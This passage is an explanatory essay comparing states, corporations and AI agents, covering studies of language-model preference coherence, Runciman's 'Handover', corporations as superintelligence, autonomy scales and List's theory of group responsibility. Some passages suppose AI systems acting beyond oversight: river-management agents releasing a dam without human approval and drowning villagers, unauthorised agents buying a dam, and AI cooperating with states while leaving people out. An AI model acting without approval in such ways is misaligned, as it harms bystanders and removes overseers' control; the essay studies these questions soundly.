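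These experiments mostly suit groups because the members want the same thing. The students all wanted a good score, and having more people to spot mistakes helped them. When ministries have different goals, somebody needs to settle what the state wants before having more people helps much.

### Asking a machine what it prefers

Researchers can give a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, hundreds of hypothetical choices, which they cannot do with a government. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made 23 models choose which of two they preferred, A or B. They asked each question many times, with the outcomes in both orders, to estimate the probability of each choice.

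They then tried to explain all of a model's choices with one set of utilities. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. It gives one half when the averages are equal and approaches one as x pulls ahead. If the fitted numbers also predict choices the researchers held back, the preferences are fairly coherent.

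Utility functions fitted larger models' preferences better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options produced cyclic preferences, compared with the quarter expected from random answers. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities also implied that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

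That last result attracted a lot of attention, but it seems to depend on how the question is asked. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o valued lives in different countries equally once it could give a neutral answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models to state preferences and offered them neutral answers, which they chose between 48% and 100% of the time. An A-or-B question makes a model's preferences look complete, because the model can't say that it has no preference. A forced ranking can still contain some information, since somebody who claims to like two films equally may pick the same one every time a friend makes her choose.

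### Changing the setting

Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results held up under new wording, translation and irrelevant extra text. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the task in which the question appeared. They had five models make the same choices either when asked directly or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and collected more than 1.2 million decisions.

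In some of the questions, the models chose which of two countries had, for example, better "vibes". Moving from one setting to another significantly changed the choices in 37% of 300 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026, was the most sensitive, with 33 significant changes out of 60, while the smallest model had 15. The most capable of the five models was therefore the least stable, the reverse of the trend Mazeika and colleagues reported. When Trhlik and colleagues repeated the utility measurements, the broad ordering of outcomes stayed the same, but exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

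A model writes a video script in the user's voice, and its choices may reflect a guess at the user's tastes. A speechwriter does the same without being incoherent. This is a weaker excuse when the value a model places on a life varies, because that value should not depend on whether the text is for a newspaper or a school.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a stricter test on newer models. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 unrelated statements. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. When models saw two versions of an outcome side by side, they recognised the better one with an average accuracy of 97%. But as an outcome improved, the rate at which models chose it over an unrelated statement rose or held steady at every step in only 59.5% of cases. The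 best result was 80.1%, for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 managed 58.6%. Both models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

The test counts even a dip from 50% to 48% as a failure, but a model that ignored the improvements altogether would pass, because its win rate would never fall. The curves for Opus 4.6 were unusually flat, so its score may be misleadingly high. The evidence that reasoning helps is more convincing. Reasoning raised the score of GPT-5.4's smallest version from 25.3% to 58.2%, above that of the full-sized model without reasoning. Model size helped much less, and the middle version beat the largest.

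Models do better on narrow questions about money. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks, and found that their preferences were almost perfectly transitive. But reordering the options, or adding a third that was plainly worse than one of the others, changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, the same weakness that the smaller gas contract exploited. These changes seldom altered the choice itself unless the model was close to indifferent.

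Buchanan and Foster also trained one model to have whatever attitude to risk they specified, so a model's coherent preference can simply be the one its trainer chose. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether models met von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and found that they did so more often when they reasoned first. But when the researchers prompted a model to show mild fear, it refused every gamble. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends using such tests to diagnose particular systems and warns against concluding from them that a model has a stable utility function.

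### A parliament in one model

When a model's preferences cycle, the cause could be random noise around a single ranking or a conflict between several coherent rankings, as in the island cabinet. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tried to tell these apart in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* by asking seven openly available models to compare cities, atomic isotopes, jokes and the victims in moral dilemmas about a runaway car.

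If noise explained the models' inconsistent choices, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule far too often for noise to explain, even when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed. One OpenAI model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

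The researchers then assumed that a model first draws one of several rankings at random and answers from it. This often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. They call the idea a "parliament of thoughts" and attribute it to training on text by millions of people with incompatible values. On the moral dilemmas, one ranking was enough to describe one Google model's answers, while a DeepSeek model's answers took nearly five, though the method becomes unreliable at five. The human answers took about 2.6, so a single model could look as divided as the many people who gave them.

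The comparison with a cabinet is only statistical. Chawla and colleagues say that models behave as if they had several rankings, but make no claim about what happens inside the models. They also did not test other explanations for cycles from social choice theory, such as comparing options on several dimensions at once. And nobody can persuade or dismiss one of a model's rankings the way a prime minister can persuade or dismiss a finance minister.

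### Hot messes

All these studies look at one kind of agent at a time. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher, compared several kinds. He had colleagues list 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and organisations. Five people ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent goal explains their behaviour. Within each of three groups (living creatures, organisations and AI models), the raters judged the smarter ones less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. The raters also judged AI models less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

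He also described it as a pilot study. The raters were all researchers he knew, and they disagreed widely about coherence. At least one ranked every organisation as smarter than any individual human because organisations are made of humans. The smartest entities may also look incoherent only because their plans are hard to follow. For example, a raid on a rival's currency reserves would seem irrational to someone who had never heard of exchange rates.

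Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a team that included Sohl-Dickstein, replaced the opinions with measurements. They gave a model the same task at least thirty times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer has no incoherence. The researchers tested three commercial models from 2025 and the open Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. Models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or acted. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second result was less clear. Averaging many attempts reduced the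 variance, but an agent can't do this after it has taken an irreversible action, such as sending an email.

A critic's post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that the paper's incoherence measure is the share of error due to variance, regardless of how large the error is. A model with tiny variance and even smaller bias would count as extremely incoherent while hardly ever going wrong, and a rock would count as perfectly coherent. The objection weakens any reassurance that powerful AI won't pursue bad goals consistently. The measure also needs a correct answer to compare with, so it can't detect a hidden goal. Hägele and colleagues' results don't conflict with the finding that reasoning helps, because they measured how errors vary between attempts, while Ajayi and colleagues measured whether preferences fit together.

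Since the only study to rank organisations beside AI models measured opinions, there is no good evidence on whether states are more or less coherent than current AI. Nobody can work out the bias and variance of American foreign policy either, because decisions such as those made in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 have no known correct answer. Routine decisions are easier to compare. Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found in *Refugee Roulette* (2007) that Colombians who applied for asylum in one Miami court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. A researcher could give a language model the same files a hundred times and measure how much its decisions varied. That would test how consistently judges and models apply a rule, which both could do well without having goals of their own.

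## How alike are states and AI agents?

Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, makes a much broader comparison than a study of a single task, such as one that gives the same asylum files to judges and to a language model. He argues that states and business corporations are themselves artificial agents, that people have lived under them for centuries, and that nobody can work out what AI will do to human life without taking them into account.

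### Runciman's older machines

Runciman describes states and corporations, such as China, the UK, BP and Amazon, in terms that also sound like a description of AI. In his account, they are machines that people have built in their own image to make life safer and easier. They can do things that no person can, and nobody fully understands how. People have come to depend on them, although they have no conscience and could destroy their makers.

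He accepts that states are not purely mechanical, because people staff them. But states and AI share agency, by which he means the ability to act in the world. Acting doesn't require thinking. A thermostat turns on the heating without thinking, and some groups of people also make things happen this way, while others act with a purpose.

Modern states and corporations also spread in a way that reminds Runciman of mechanical reproduction. The Roman Empire lasted longer than any state that exists today, but in its time people found it very hard to transplant a form of government. Modern states have something like a blueprint, which works for people as different as the Danes and the South Koreans. Runciman therefore thinks a modern state has more in common with a smart machine than with ancient Rome.

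Futurists use "the Singularity" for a moment when technology changes what it is to be human. Runciman thinks this has already happened once. After millennia of near stagnation, economic output grew enormously over the past two centuries and life expectancy more than doubled. Modern states and corporations helped to bring this about, and they also had the power to build computers. AI is therefore a product of these older machines, and it arrives in a world they dominate.

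Runciman concludes that the future depends less on how people get on with AI than on how states, corporations and AI systems deal with one another. States and corporations may fight for control of AI, and the United States, China, the EU and India are already taking different approaches. Alternatively, states, corporations and AI systems may cooperate and leave people out. States and corporations have always been made up partly of people, but Runciman thinks AI could change that. People will then have to choose which artificial agents to side with.

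In *Cyborgs Old & New*, a favourable review, Smith took this to mean that people must first repair their states and corporations, because humanity can't act as one and needs these older machines to restrain AI. Yet Smith thinks both are using AI in ways that undermine freedom, and that neither looks likely to contain it.

In the scathing *David Runciman's armchair politics*, Eagleton (2023) argues that modern institutions are not the only ones that spread, since feudalism also spread over large parts of the world. He attributes the differences between Britain and Bolivia to colonialism, conflict and revolution, which an account based on copying leaves out. He also rejects the idea that "we" handed over control to states that stood above society. He says that states served a particular class by forcing open markets and securing cheap labour, and that for colonised peoples the handover was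 a "smash-and-grab".

The objection about class weakens Runciman's history more than it weakens the comparison with AI. A state that serves a class resembles an AI system that serves the company that owns it, as most AI systems do today. The objection about copying is more damaging to the comparison. A new state can quickly copy Britain's company law, but not the judges and clerks who make it work.

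Eagleton also complains that Runciman never properly defines "artificial" and uses it to mean little more than "collective". The word does cover two different things here. A state is artificial because it exists by human arrangement and can act only through representatives, whereas an AI system is artificial because engineers made it, and it can send an email without a representative.

### A fourth kind of actor

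Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite Runciman in support of their proposal to count some AI systems as a fourth actor in society. They say the claim is "functional, not ontological", meaning that it concerns the part a system plays among other actors and leaves open whether the system is conscious, has moral standing or ought to be a legal person. They point out that people didn't have to find a soul in a corporation before treating it as an actor. People were already bargaining with corporations and regulating them, and the law followed.

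The paper counts an entity as an actor if others have to organise their behaviour around what it does, if they treat its outputs as decisions that require a response, and if they can't easily bypass or override it. When the pandemic cancelled British school exams in 2020, for example, the government used an algorithm to assign A-level grades. Students had to plan around the grades and couldn't easily bypass them, so the algorithm seems to qualify.

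But a traffic light seems to qualify too. Drivers organise their journeys around it, treat red as an order and can't override it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues can reply that their actors also combine information from huge numbers of people, contain value judgements, are hard to explain fully, even for their designers, and are hard to remove. A traffic light has few of these qualities. But an old-fashioned credit-scoring formula has most of them if the lender keeps it secret, and few people would liken it to the state.

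Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, objects to talking about AI as an ethical agent. She grants that a language model may meet List and Pettit's conditions for agency. Its internal numbers would count as representations of the world, its instructions and later training as its goals, and writing text as action. But for ethical questions, she would treat AI as the outcome of political processes in which people with conflicting aims compete.

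Amazon's recruiting tool, which Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also discuss, shows the difference. Amazon found that the tool marked down any résumé containing the word "women's" because it had learned from past hiring in an industry dominated by men. An applicant trying to pass the screening has to treat the tool as something that makes decisions. Dai's approach is more useful for explaining why the tool preferred men, because it leads back to the people who chose its training examples. The two approaches don't conflict, because a functional claim doesn't imply that the tool wanted anything.

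### Are corporations already superintelligent?

Some writers go further than Runciman and say that the superintelligence people fear already exists, as in Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*. In a BuzzFeed article, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang similarly observed that an AI that pursues one goal and ignores everything else sounds very much like modern capitalism, and suggested that technology billionaires had imagined a devil in their own image.

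The answer depends partly on how superintelligence is defined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms in a 2014 book. A speed superintelligence, as *Superintelligence 5* summarises him, does what a human does but faster. A quality superintelligence thinks far better than any human. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, in the wording of EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general fields. Existing corporations can hardly outstrip everything that exists. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* accordingly says that Bostrom reserves the term "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems, though corporations are strong examples of collective intelligence.

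This leaves open whether corporations resemble a superintelligence in the ways that matter. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, answers "kind of" in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*. SpaceX designs better rockets than any one engineer could, because it can combine specialists in engines, aerodynamics and electronics. Miles calls this superhumanly broad intelligence. Strategy is different because nobody can divide a clever idea into parts. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a team of people from all over the world who cooperated over the internet.

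A group can still collect everybody's ideas and keep the best. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best of two ideas then averages about 111, the best of a hundred about 150, and the best of a thousand about 165. Miles simulated this model and reports lower figures for the two larger groups, about 125 and 135, but the gains tail off in the same way. The average best idea grows only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of the group's size, so ten times as many people add very little.

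Real companies do worse than the model because their employees' ideas are similar and somebody has to recognise the best one. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that an expert commentator thought was a mistake, but it contributed greatly to winning the game. Miles says that if an employee of a Go-playing corporation had suggested the move, the managers would almost certainly have rejected it.

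Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* reaches much the same conclusion. Boeing designs far better airliners than any of its engineers could alone, but corporate strategy is more like playing Go than designing an airliner, and companies often choose worse strategies than their smartest employee would. Companies also can't improve the minds of their staff, whereas a superintelligent program might rewrite its own code.

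Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, attacked the reasoning behind the comparison in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agrees that corporations and future AI systems may share something important, since both can pursue a goal without regard for other things people value. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company has no incentive to act on this. But Chiang used the likeness to dismiss fears of AI, which Alexander compares to noticing that a fusion power plant would work like a star and concluding that nobody will ever build one.

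He is right that a resemblance between two dangers can't show that one of them is imaginary. Several of his readers replied that Chiang was mainly writing about capitalism and using AI to illustrate it, and on that reading the argument mostly survives. Arbital also rejects the reassuring analogy that people will cope with AI because they have coped with corporations. Managers fear prison and bad publicity, and they face rivals of about the same size and intelligence. A much cleverer program might not face these constraints.

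### Comparing them feature by feature

The argument about superintelligence concerns ability, but whether an AI could be like a state depends just as much on what the two consist of and what other people can do about them.

A state consists of people, who can refuse orders. A general who wants conscripts to fire on a crowd has to worry about whether each regiment will obey. Arbital makes the same point about tobacco companies, which have behaved appallingly but whose employees would still object to killing everybody, themselves included, for the firm's goals. Individuals also have their own reasons to hold back. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, its shareholders might profit, but the employees who arranged it would risk prison. An AI agent consists of software. Developers train models to decline some requests, so software can refuse in a sense, but whoever controls the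 model can train this behaviour away, and every new copy then lacks it.

**Speed.** Miles borrows a distinction from computer networks between throughput, the amount of work a system finishes in a given time, and latency, the delay before it responds. A parcel of disks in the post has high throughput because it carries a vast amount of data, but it takes days to arrive. Organisations can also have high throughput. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a large accounting firm, which gets through far more work than one accountant. But no organisation can react faster than the people who have to agree. American officials, for example, waited ten days for their photographs of Cuba. An AI agent can combine high throughput with a delay of seconds. Miles thinks slowness is a big part of why corporations have stayed controllable, since even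 governments can sometimes keep up with them. A government that uses AI agents gains this speed only where it lets them act without human approval.

**Copying and merging.** Anyone with a model's files and enough computers can run a thousand copies within hours. Arbital predicts that copies of a superintelligent program will cooperate perfectly, but current models can give different answers to the same question, so their copies may well interfere with each other. States copy each other's laws but hardly ever whole administrations. States also merge. When West and East Germany united in 1990, the West's constitution took effect in the East immediately, but replacing judges and rebuilding offices took years. Two AI agents can pool their records in seconds, and developers can sometimes combine two closely related models into one by averaging their internal numbers.

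**Identity over time.** Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, ask when one AI agent becomes a different one. Giving a model memory or access to other software can change what it does so much that officials may need to assess it again. Suppose an airline replaces the model behind its booking agent but keeps the agent's name, instructions and customer records. It is hard to say whether this is the same agent, but nobody needs to decide, because the airline owes the refunds either way. People do need to know whether a state is still the same one, because creditors and treaty partners have claims on it. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, its two successors had to divide its property and debts. An AI agent has no debts of its own, so much of the reason for settling a state's identity doesn't apply to it.

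A minister can defend a decision in parliament, apologise and promise to change the rules. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think that AI has no equivalent. Its legitimacy comes from the people who rely on it, and only they can repair the damage when it fails. The exam algorithm of 2020 marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and the government, unable to defend the grades, went back to teachers' assessments. The claim fits that algorithm better than it fits a language model, which will explain any decision if asked. The explanation may not describe what produced the decision, but official explanations can have the same defect. A judge may, for example, vote that no contract existed because she prefers the verdict that follows. The more important difference is that a court's published reasons bind it, at least loosely, in the next case, while a model isn't bound by the reasons it gave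 yesterday unless the organisation using it keeps a record and holds the model to it.

Nobody can shut down a state the way a court can wind up a company. A state ends through conquest, union or break-up, or because its own officials stop carrying out orders. Stopping an AI agent is usually easier than ending a state or a company, since the operator can end the program. But this gets harder if other people hold copies, or if an organisation's staff no longer know how to work without it. Ministers could drop the exam algorithm quickly because teachers were still able to grade students. The British welfare department paused only parts of its fraud-detection system, which had wrongly flagged about 200,000 claims.

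### How autonomous are AI agents?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe an AI agent by a profile with four parts, each on a scale from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. They adapted the scale from the one that engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 3 the system does most tasks by itself but needs its principal, the person or group it works for, to make the critical decisions. At level 5 it does everything without oversight.
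- Efficacy is how much the agent can change its surroundings. The score combines the size of its effects with the kind of place it acts in, which may be a simulation, a world it can affect only through people, or the physical world.
- Goal complexity runs from one simple aim to many aims that the agent must balance and put in order. At level 5 the agent can also generate goals of its own.
- Generality runs from a single skill to every mental task that humans can do.

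| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These systems are now old, but their scores show why a single ranking of AI agents would mislead. The car is the most autonomous of the four but can do little except drive. At level 5 autonomy the principal has lost control, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider it undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its abilities are significantly limited and its aims reliably match those of its makers.

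A state would score very high on efficacy and generality. Its autonomy is harder to score, because the scale measures independence from a principal. If the citizens are the principal, the score depends on the constitution. Swiss voters can strike down a new law in a referendum, so their state would score lower on autonomy than Hobbes's, whose subjects give up all control at the start.

The profile also scores operational autonomy separately from the ability to generate goals, though people often confuse the two. The autonomy score corresponds to operational autonomy, so an agent can reach level 5 while pursuing an aim that somebody else gave it. Generating its own goals belongs to the top of the goal-complexity scale, so what political scientists mean by an autonomous state is closer to level 5 on that scale.

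The best-known attempt to measure how much AI agents can do unaided comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model succeeds at in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a length of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, a model from 2023. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

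The 16-hour figure is the time a person would need for the task, and the model may finish much sooner. The model also fails half the time at that length, which few employers would accept from somebody working unsupervised. The testers choose the task and decide what counts as success. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel discuss this kind of measurement under goal complexity, which seems right, because it shows how long a piece of work a person could hand over but gives little evidence of whether a system could decide what work to do.

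### Matching the senses of autonomy

States and AI agents are most alike in bureaucratic autonomy. If managers stop checking an AI system's recommendations, the system could gain the same influence over them that a trusted agency has over politicians, without seeking it. The resemblance is weaker for the other senses of autonomy, and two of them have no counterpart in current AI systems.

| Sense of state autonomy | Nearest counterpart in an AI system | Where the likeness fails |
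|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty: no other state has legal authority over it | None | Every system runs on somebody's computers, under some state's law |
| Skinner's state: its debts and property outlast rulers and ruled | None | A name and records can survive an update, but a person or company owes the debts and owns the property |
| Relative autonomy: free of direct control by the dominant class, but tied to its economic order | A system that works without daily instructions but has to earn money for its owner | The owner can retrain or switch off the system directly |
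| Autonomy from society: its goals don't simply reflect the demands of social groups | A system with lasting goals that no developer or user gave it | Training can produce preferences that nobody intended, but the evidence that they stay stable from one setting to another is weak |
| Despotic power: rulers act without routine negotiation | High operational autonomy, where a system acts without asking for approval | Somebody gave the system its permissions and can normally withdraw them |
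| Bureaucratic autonomy: politicians defer to an agency's own plans | A system whose users follow its recommendations because they trust it or can't check it | An agency's staff have aims of their own and cultivate allies, while a system may have influence without either |

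## Can groups and AI systems be responsible or have rights?

An AI system whose users follow its recommendations without checking them can do serious harm that no user intended. Organisations have always been able to do the same. In 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company running it was sloppy from top to bottom. But the law required a liable individual, and nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the harm.

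In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) uses the ferry as an example of a responsibility gap, a harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone fully responsible. He thinks courts can close this gap by holding the company responsible in its own right. But he doesn't infer the company's responsibility from the gap alone, because sometimes nobody is responsible for a harm. He imagines a freak stampede in a town centre that injures people although the pedestrians, the police and the council did nothing wrong. To treat the ferry differently, he has to show that a company, unlike a crowd, can bear responsibility.

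### What responsibility requires

On List's account, an entity can bear responsibility if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Moral agency: it is an agent that can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and these judgements can guide what it does.
- Relevant information: it has the information it needs to judge its choices, or can reasonably get it.
- Free choice: it has enough freedom and control over what it does.

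A cat that steals a sardine is an agent, but it fails the first condition, so nobody blames it. A ferry company can meet all three conditions. It can have a safety committee with the power to stop a sailing, find out about the risks as easily as any individual could, and choose to sail later. Whether a particular company meets them depends on how it is organised. List suggests that governments should license powerful organisations only if they can show that they meet the conditions.

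Employees and directors may be responsible too, for carrying out a decision, approving it or designing the organisation that made it, but their shares of responsibility need not add up to the whole. Suppose a board votes seven to two to skip a repair, and a ship sinks. Removing any one of the seven votes would not have changed the result. List mentions another test, which asks whether a person's contribution was necessary to some set of contributions that was enough for the result. Five votes were enough, and each of the seven directors belongs to a set of exactly five, so by this test they all share the responsibility. But if only people who voted for an outcome can be responsible for it, nobody is responsible in the case of the three workers, whose company gave up their pay rise although each of them opposed doing so.

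### From ferries to software

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List applies this reasoning to AI. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on the article, sets out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Organised groups and truly autonomous AI systems both qualify as agents.
2. Both can do things that would make a human responsible but for which no human is fully responsible. A diagnostic program that keeps learning from new patients, for example, may make a mistake that its developers could not have predicted.
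3. In high-stakes fields such as war, medicine and finance, these gaps are unacceptable, because they allow decisions for which nobody is accountable and may leave victims without redress.
4. Society deals with groups by holding the groups themselves responsible. An AI system could in principle be responsible too, if it met the same three conditions.
5. Regulators should therefore allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have built it to be a moral agent, or somebody has agreed to take on the liability, or both.

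Suppose three provinces share a river and set up an authority to manage its dams. Over ten years, AI agents take over forecasting the rain, planning the releases and opening the gates, all without asking anybody. One night, during a storm, they open the gates of an old dam to keep it from bursting, and twelve people drown in a village downstream. An inquiry finds that no human ordered or approved the release. The engineers had tested the system carefully, and the agents had learned to handle storms this way from years of running the dams.

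The engineers don't seem to deserve the blame for twelve deaths. But the provincial governments chose to let the agents act without approval, so an inquiry should examine that choice closely before it concludes that there is a responsibility gap. If the governments ignored warnings, much of the responsibility is theirs. If the choice was reasonable, for instance because floods had killed far more people when humans ran the dams, a gap remains. List doesn't commit to whether such gaps are inevitable or only possible.

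The agents had a forecast and could have kept the gates shut, so they plausibly met the second and third conditions. The first condition is harder to meet. A language model can write a sensible paragraph about whether to flood a village to save a dam, but List's condition requires that such judgements guide what the system does. Models' choices change a lot when only the task around the question changes, so there isn't much reason to think their judgements reliably guide what they do.

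### Who should carry the cost?

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* rejects both halves of List's condition. Moral AI is still highly theoretical, and even the narrower task of removing bias from medical software has gone badly. Doctors misdiagnose and injure patients even in the best hospitals. A program that made fewer mistakes would be worth having even if it wasn't a moral agent, and regulators could withdraw it if it became dangerous.

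This would be a serious objection if List required moral agency in every case, but he would also allow the program if somebody accepted liability for it. The comment argues that this is unfair. List set out to allocate responsibility correctly, but his solution makes people liable for harm that, by his own assumption, isn't fully their fault. The law already does this for contaminated food, but an errant AI-enabled military strike could do far more damage. Directors control their company and agreed to answer for it, but nobody has that sort of control over a program that keeps learning after its sale. Its developers lose contact with it, and the hospital that bought it may not notice every change.

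The unfairness complaint seems weaker than the comment suggests. A firm that sells a diagnostic program and agrees to cover the program's mistakes can charge more or buy insurance, and if it dislikes the terms it can sell something else. The comment replies that someone suitable would still have to take on that role, but the company that earns the money seems suitable enough. Finding someone suitable is much harder when volunteers wrote the program and gave it away.

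The comment's point about compensation is a stronger objection. A no-fault insurance scheme could pay everyone injured by medical AI without anybody being liable, and a similar fund could pay the families in the flooded village. List could answer that liability also gives developers a reason to make their systems safe, whereas a common fund does so only if the makers of dangerous systems have to pay more into it. Paying the families from a fund also wouldn't establish whether anyone did wrong.

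The comment is also right that liability agreements don't require a special theory of AI agency. If the river authority has agreed to pay for whatever its agents do, it owes the families money for the same reason it would if a rusty gate had failed.

### Two theories of state responsibility

The river authority is a public body that acts in its own name, so theories of state responsibility are relevant to it. In *Moral agents and legal persons*, Fleming (2017) distinguishes two. On the agential theory, which dominates philosophy and international relations, a state can be responsible because it is a moral agent, much as a human being is. On the functional theory, which prevails in international law, a state is responsible because it is a legal person that acts through individuals, as a homeowner acts through an estate agent. Fleming favours the functional theory and suggests states can be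 "moral principals" instead of moral agents.

The functional theory easily explains how a state can owe money borrowed by a dead king without having a mind. Fleming thinks it also explains why international law does not hold states criminally responsible. If a solicitor loses her client's case through carelessness, the client may have to pay the other side's costs, but it would be strange to send him to prison for her mistake.

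Holding a state responsible also burdens innocent people. Introducing his later book, *Leviathan on a Leash*, Fleming asks why young Greeks should suffer for debts that earlier governments ran up, or Iraqis for a war started by a dictator who terrorised them. He thinks holding a state responsible is "inherently tragic and lamentable", but that it can be legitimate in politics even though it would be unjust between individuals.

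The two theories give different results for the flood. On the agential theory, the authority is responsible only if it can make moral judgements and act on them. Ten years earlier it probably could, because it had human managers. The provinces then replaced them with software agents whose moral agency is doubtful, so the authority may have stopped being responsible for anything. An organisation should not be able to escape responsibility by automating its staff. On the functional theory, the authority owes the families compensation because the provinces put the agents in charge of the gates and the agents acted in its name, whether or not the software understood that people lived in the village.

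But for Hobbes, an actor who exceeds his authority binds only himself. If the agents' instructions forbade them to flood inhabited land, the authority could claim that the release wasn't its act, and the families can't collect anything from a program. International lawyers avoid this result for states by attributing to a state whatever its officials do in their official capacity, even against orders. The same rule would make the river authority responsible for the release.

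So the functional theory suits an AI-run institution that people have set up much better than an independent one. In the model that Fleming takes from Hobbes, the subjects who authorise a state's representatives also share the burdens that the state takes on, so taxpayers in the three provinces would pay for the flood. Suppose instead that a group of AI agents, authorised by no government or company, had bought the dam with money from selling electricity. They would have released the water in nobody's name, and no taxpayers would be liable for the damage. The families could seize any assets the agents held that a court could reach. Only the agential theory would give the families a reason to hold the AI body itself responsible, and only if it was a moral agent.

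### Rights with and without consciousness

If an organisation can have duties, it might seem to deserve rights, and List thinks it can have some. A university needs the rights to own buildings, employ staff and go to court, and people benefit from how it uses them. He calls these rights derivative because they rest on somebody else's interests. Non-derivative rights belong to those who matter for their own sake, and he argues that no organisation has any. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the US Supreme Court extended some free-speech rights to corporations. On List's view, the only good defence of that decision would be that it served human society, which he considers contentious at the least.

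He reaches this view by asking what makes something matter for its own sake. If the answer were being human, chimpanzees wouldn't matter. If it were agency, BP and self-driving cars would matter. If it were moral agency, a well-run oil company would matter and chimpanzees still wouldn't. So he settles on consciousness, or at least the potential for it, as a necessary condition. There has to be something it is like to be the entity, as there is for a bat. On this view, a government could let the river agents hold money if that helped people, and take the money away when the arrangement stopped helping.

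### Is the United States conscious?

States fail List's test only if they have no experiences. The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that the United States probably has experiences if materialism, the view that everything, including minds, is physical, is true. Materialists need some physical or functional test for consciousness, and Schwitzgebel thinks it should be broad enough to include small mammals and highly intelligent aliens whose bodies might be nothing like ours. The United States seems to pass such a test because its inhabitants exchange an enormous amount of information, it monitors itself, and it has long responded to its surroundings in sophisticated ways.

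Schwitzgebel means this more strongly than Pettit, who also accepts a kind of group consciousness. In *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019), Schwitzgebel describes Pettit's version as deliberately mild, and says Pettit hopes it will interest philosophers without being too mysterious. But Schwitzgebel's own conclusion is conditional, so someone who finds it absurd can give up materialism or look for a stricter test.

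List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, looks for a stricter test. He agrees that groups can be aware of things. The FBI can be aware of a fact in an investigation, and his university more or less goes to sleep in the holidays and wakes up if there is a scandal. But such awareness only requires that a group can access and use information. To test for experience, he turns to integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his collaborators. They hold that a system is conscious to the degree that its parts depend on one another, as measured by a quantity called Φ (phi).

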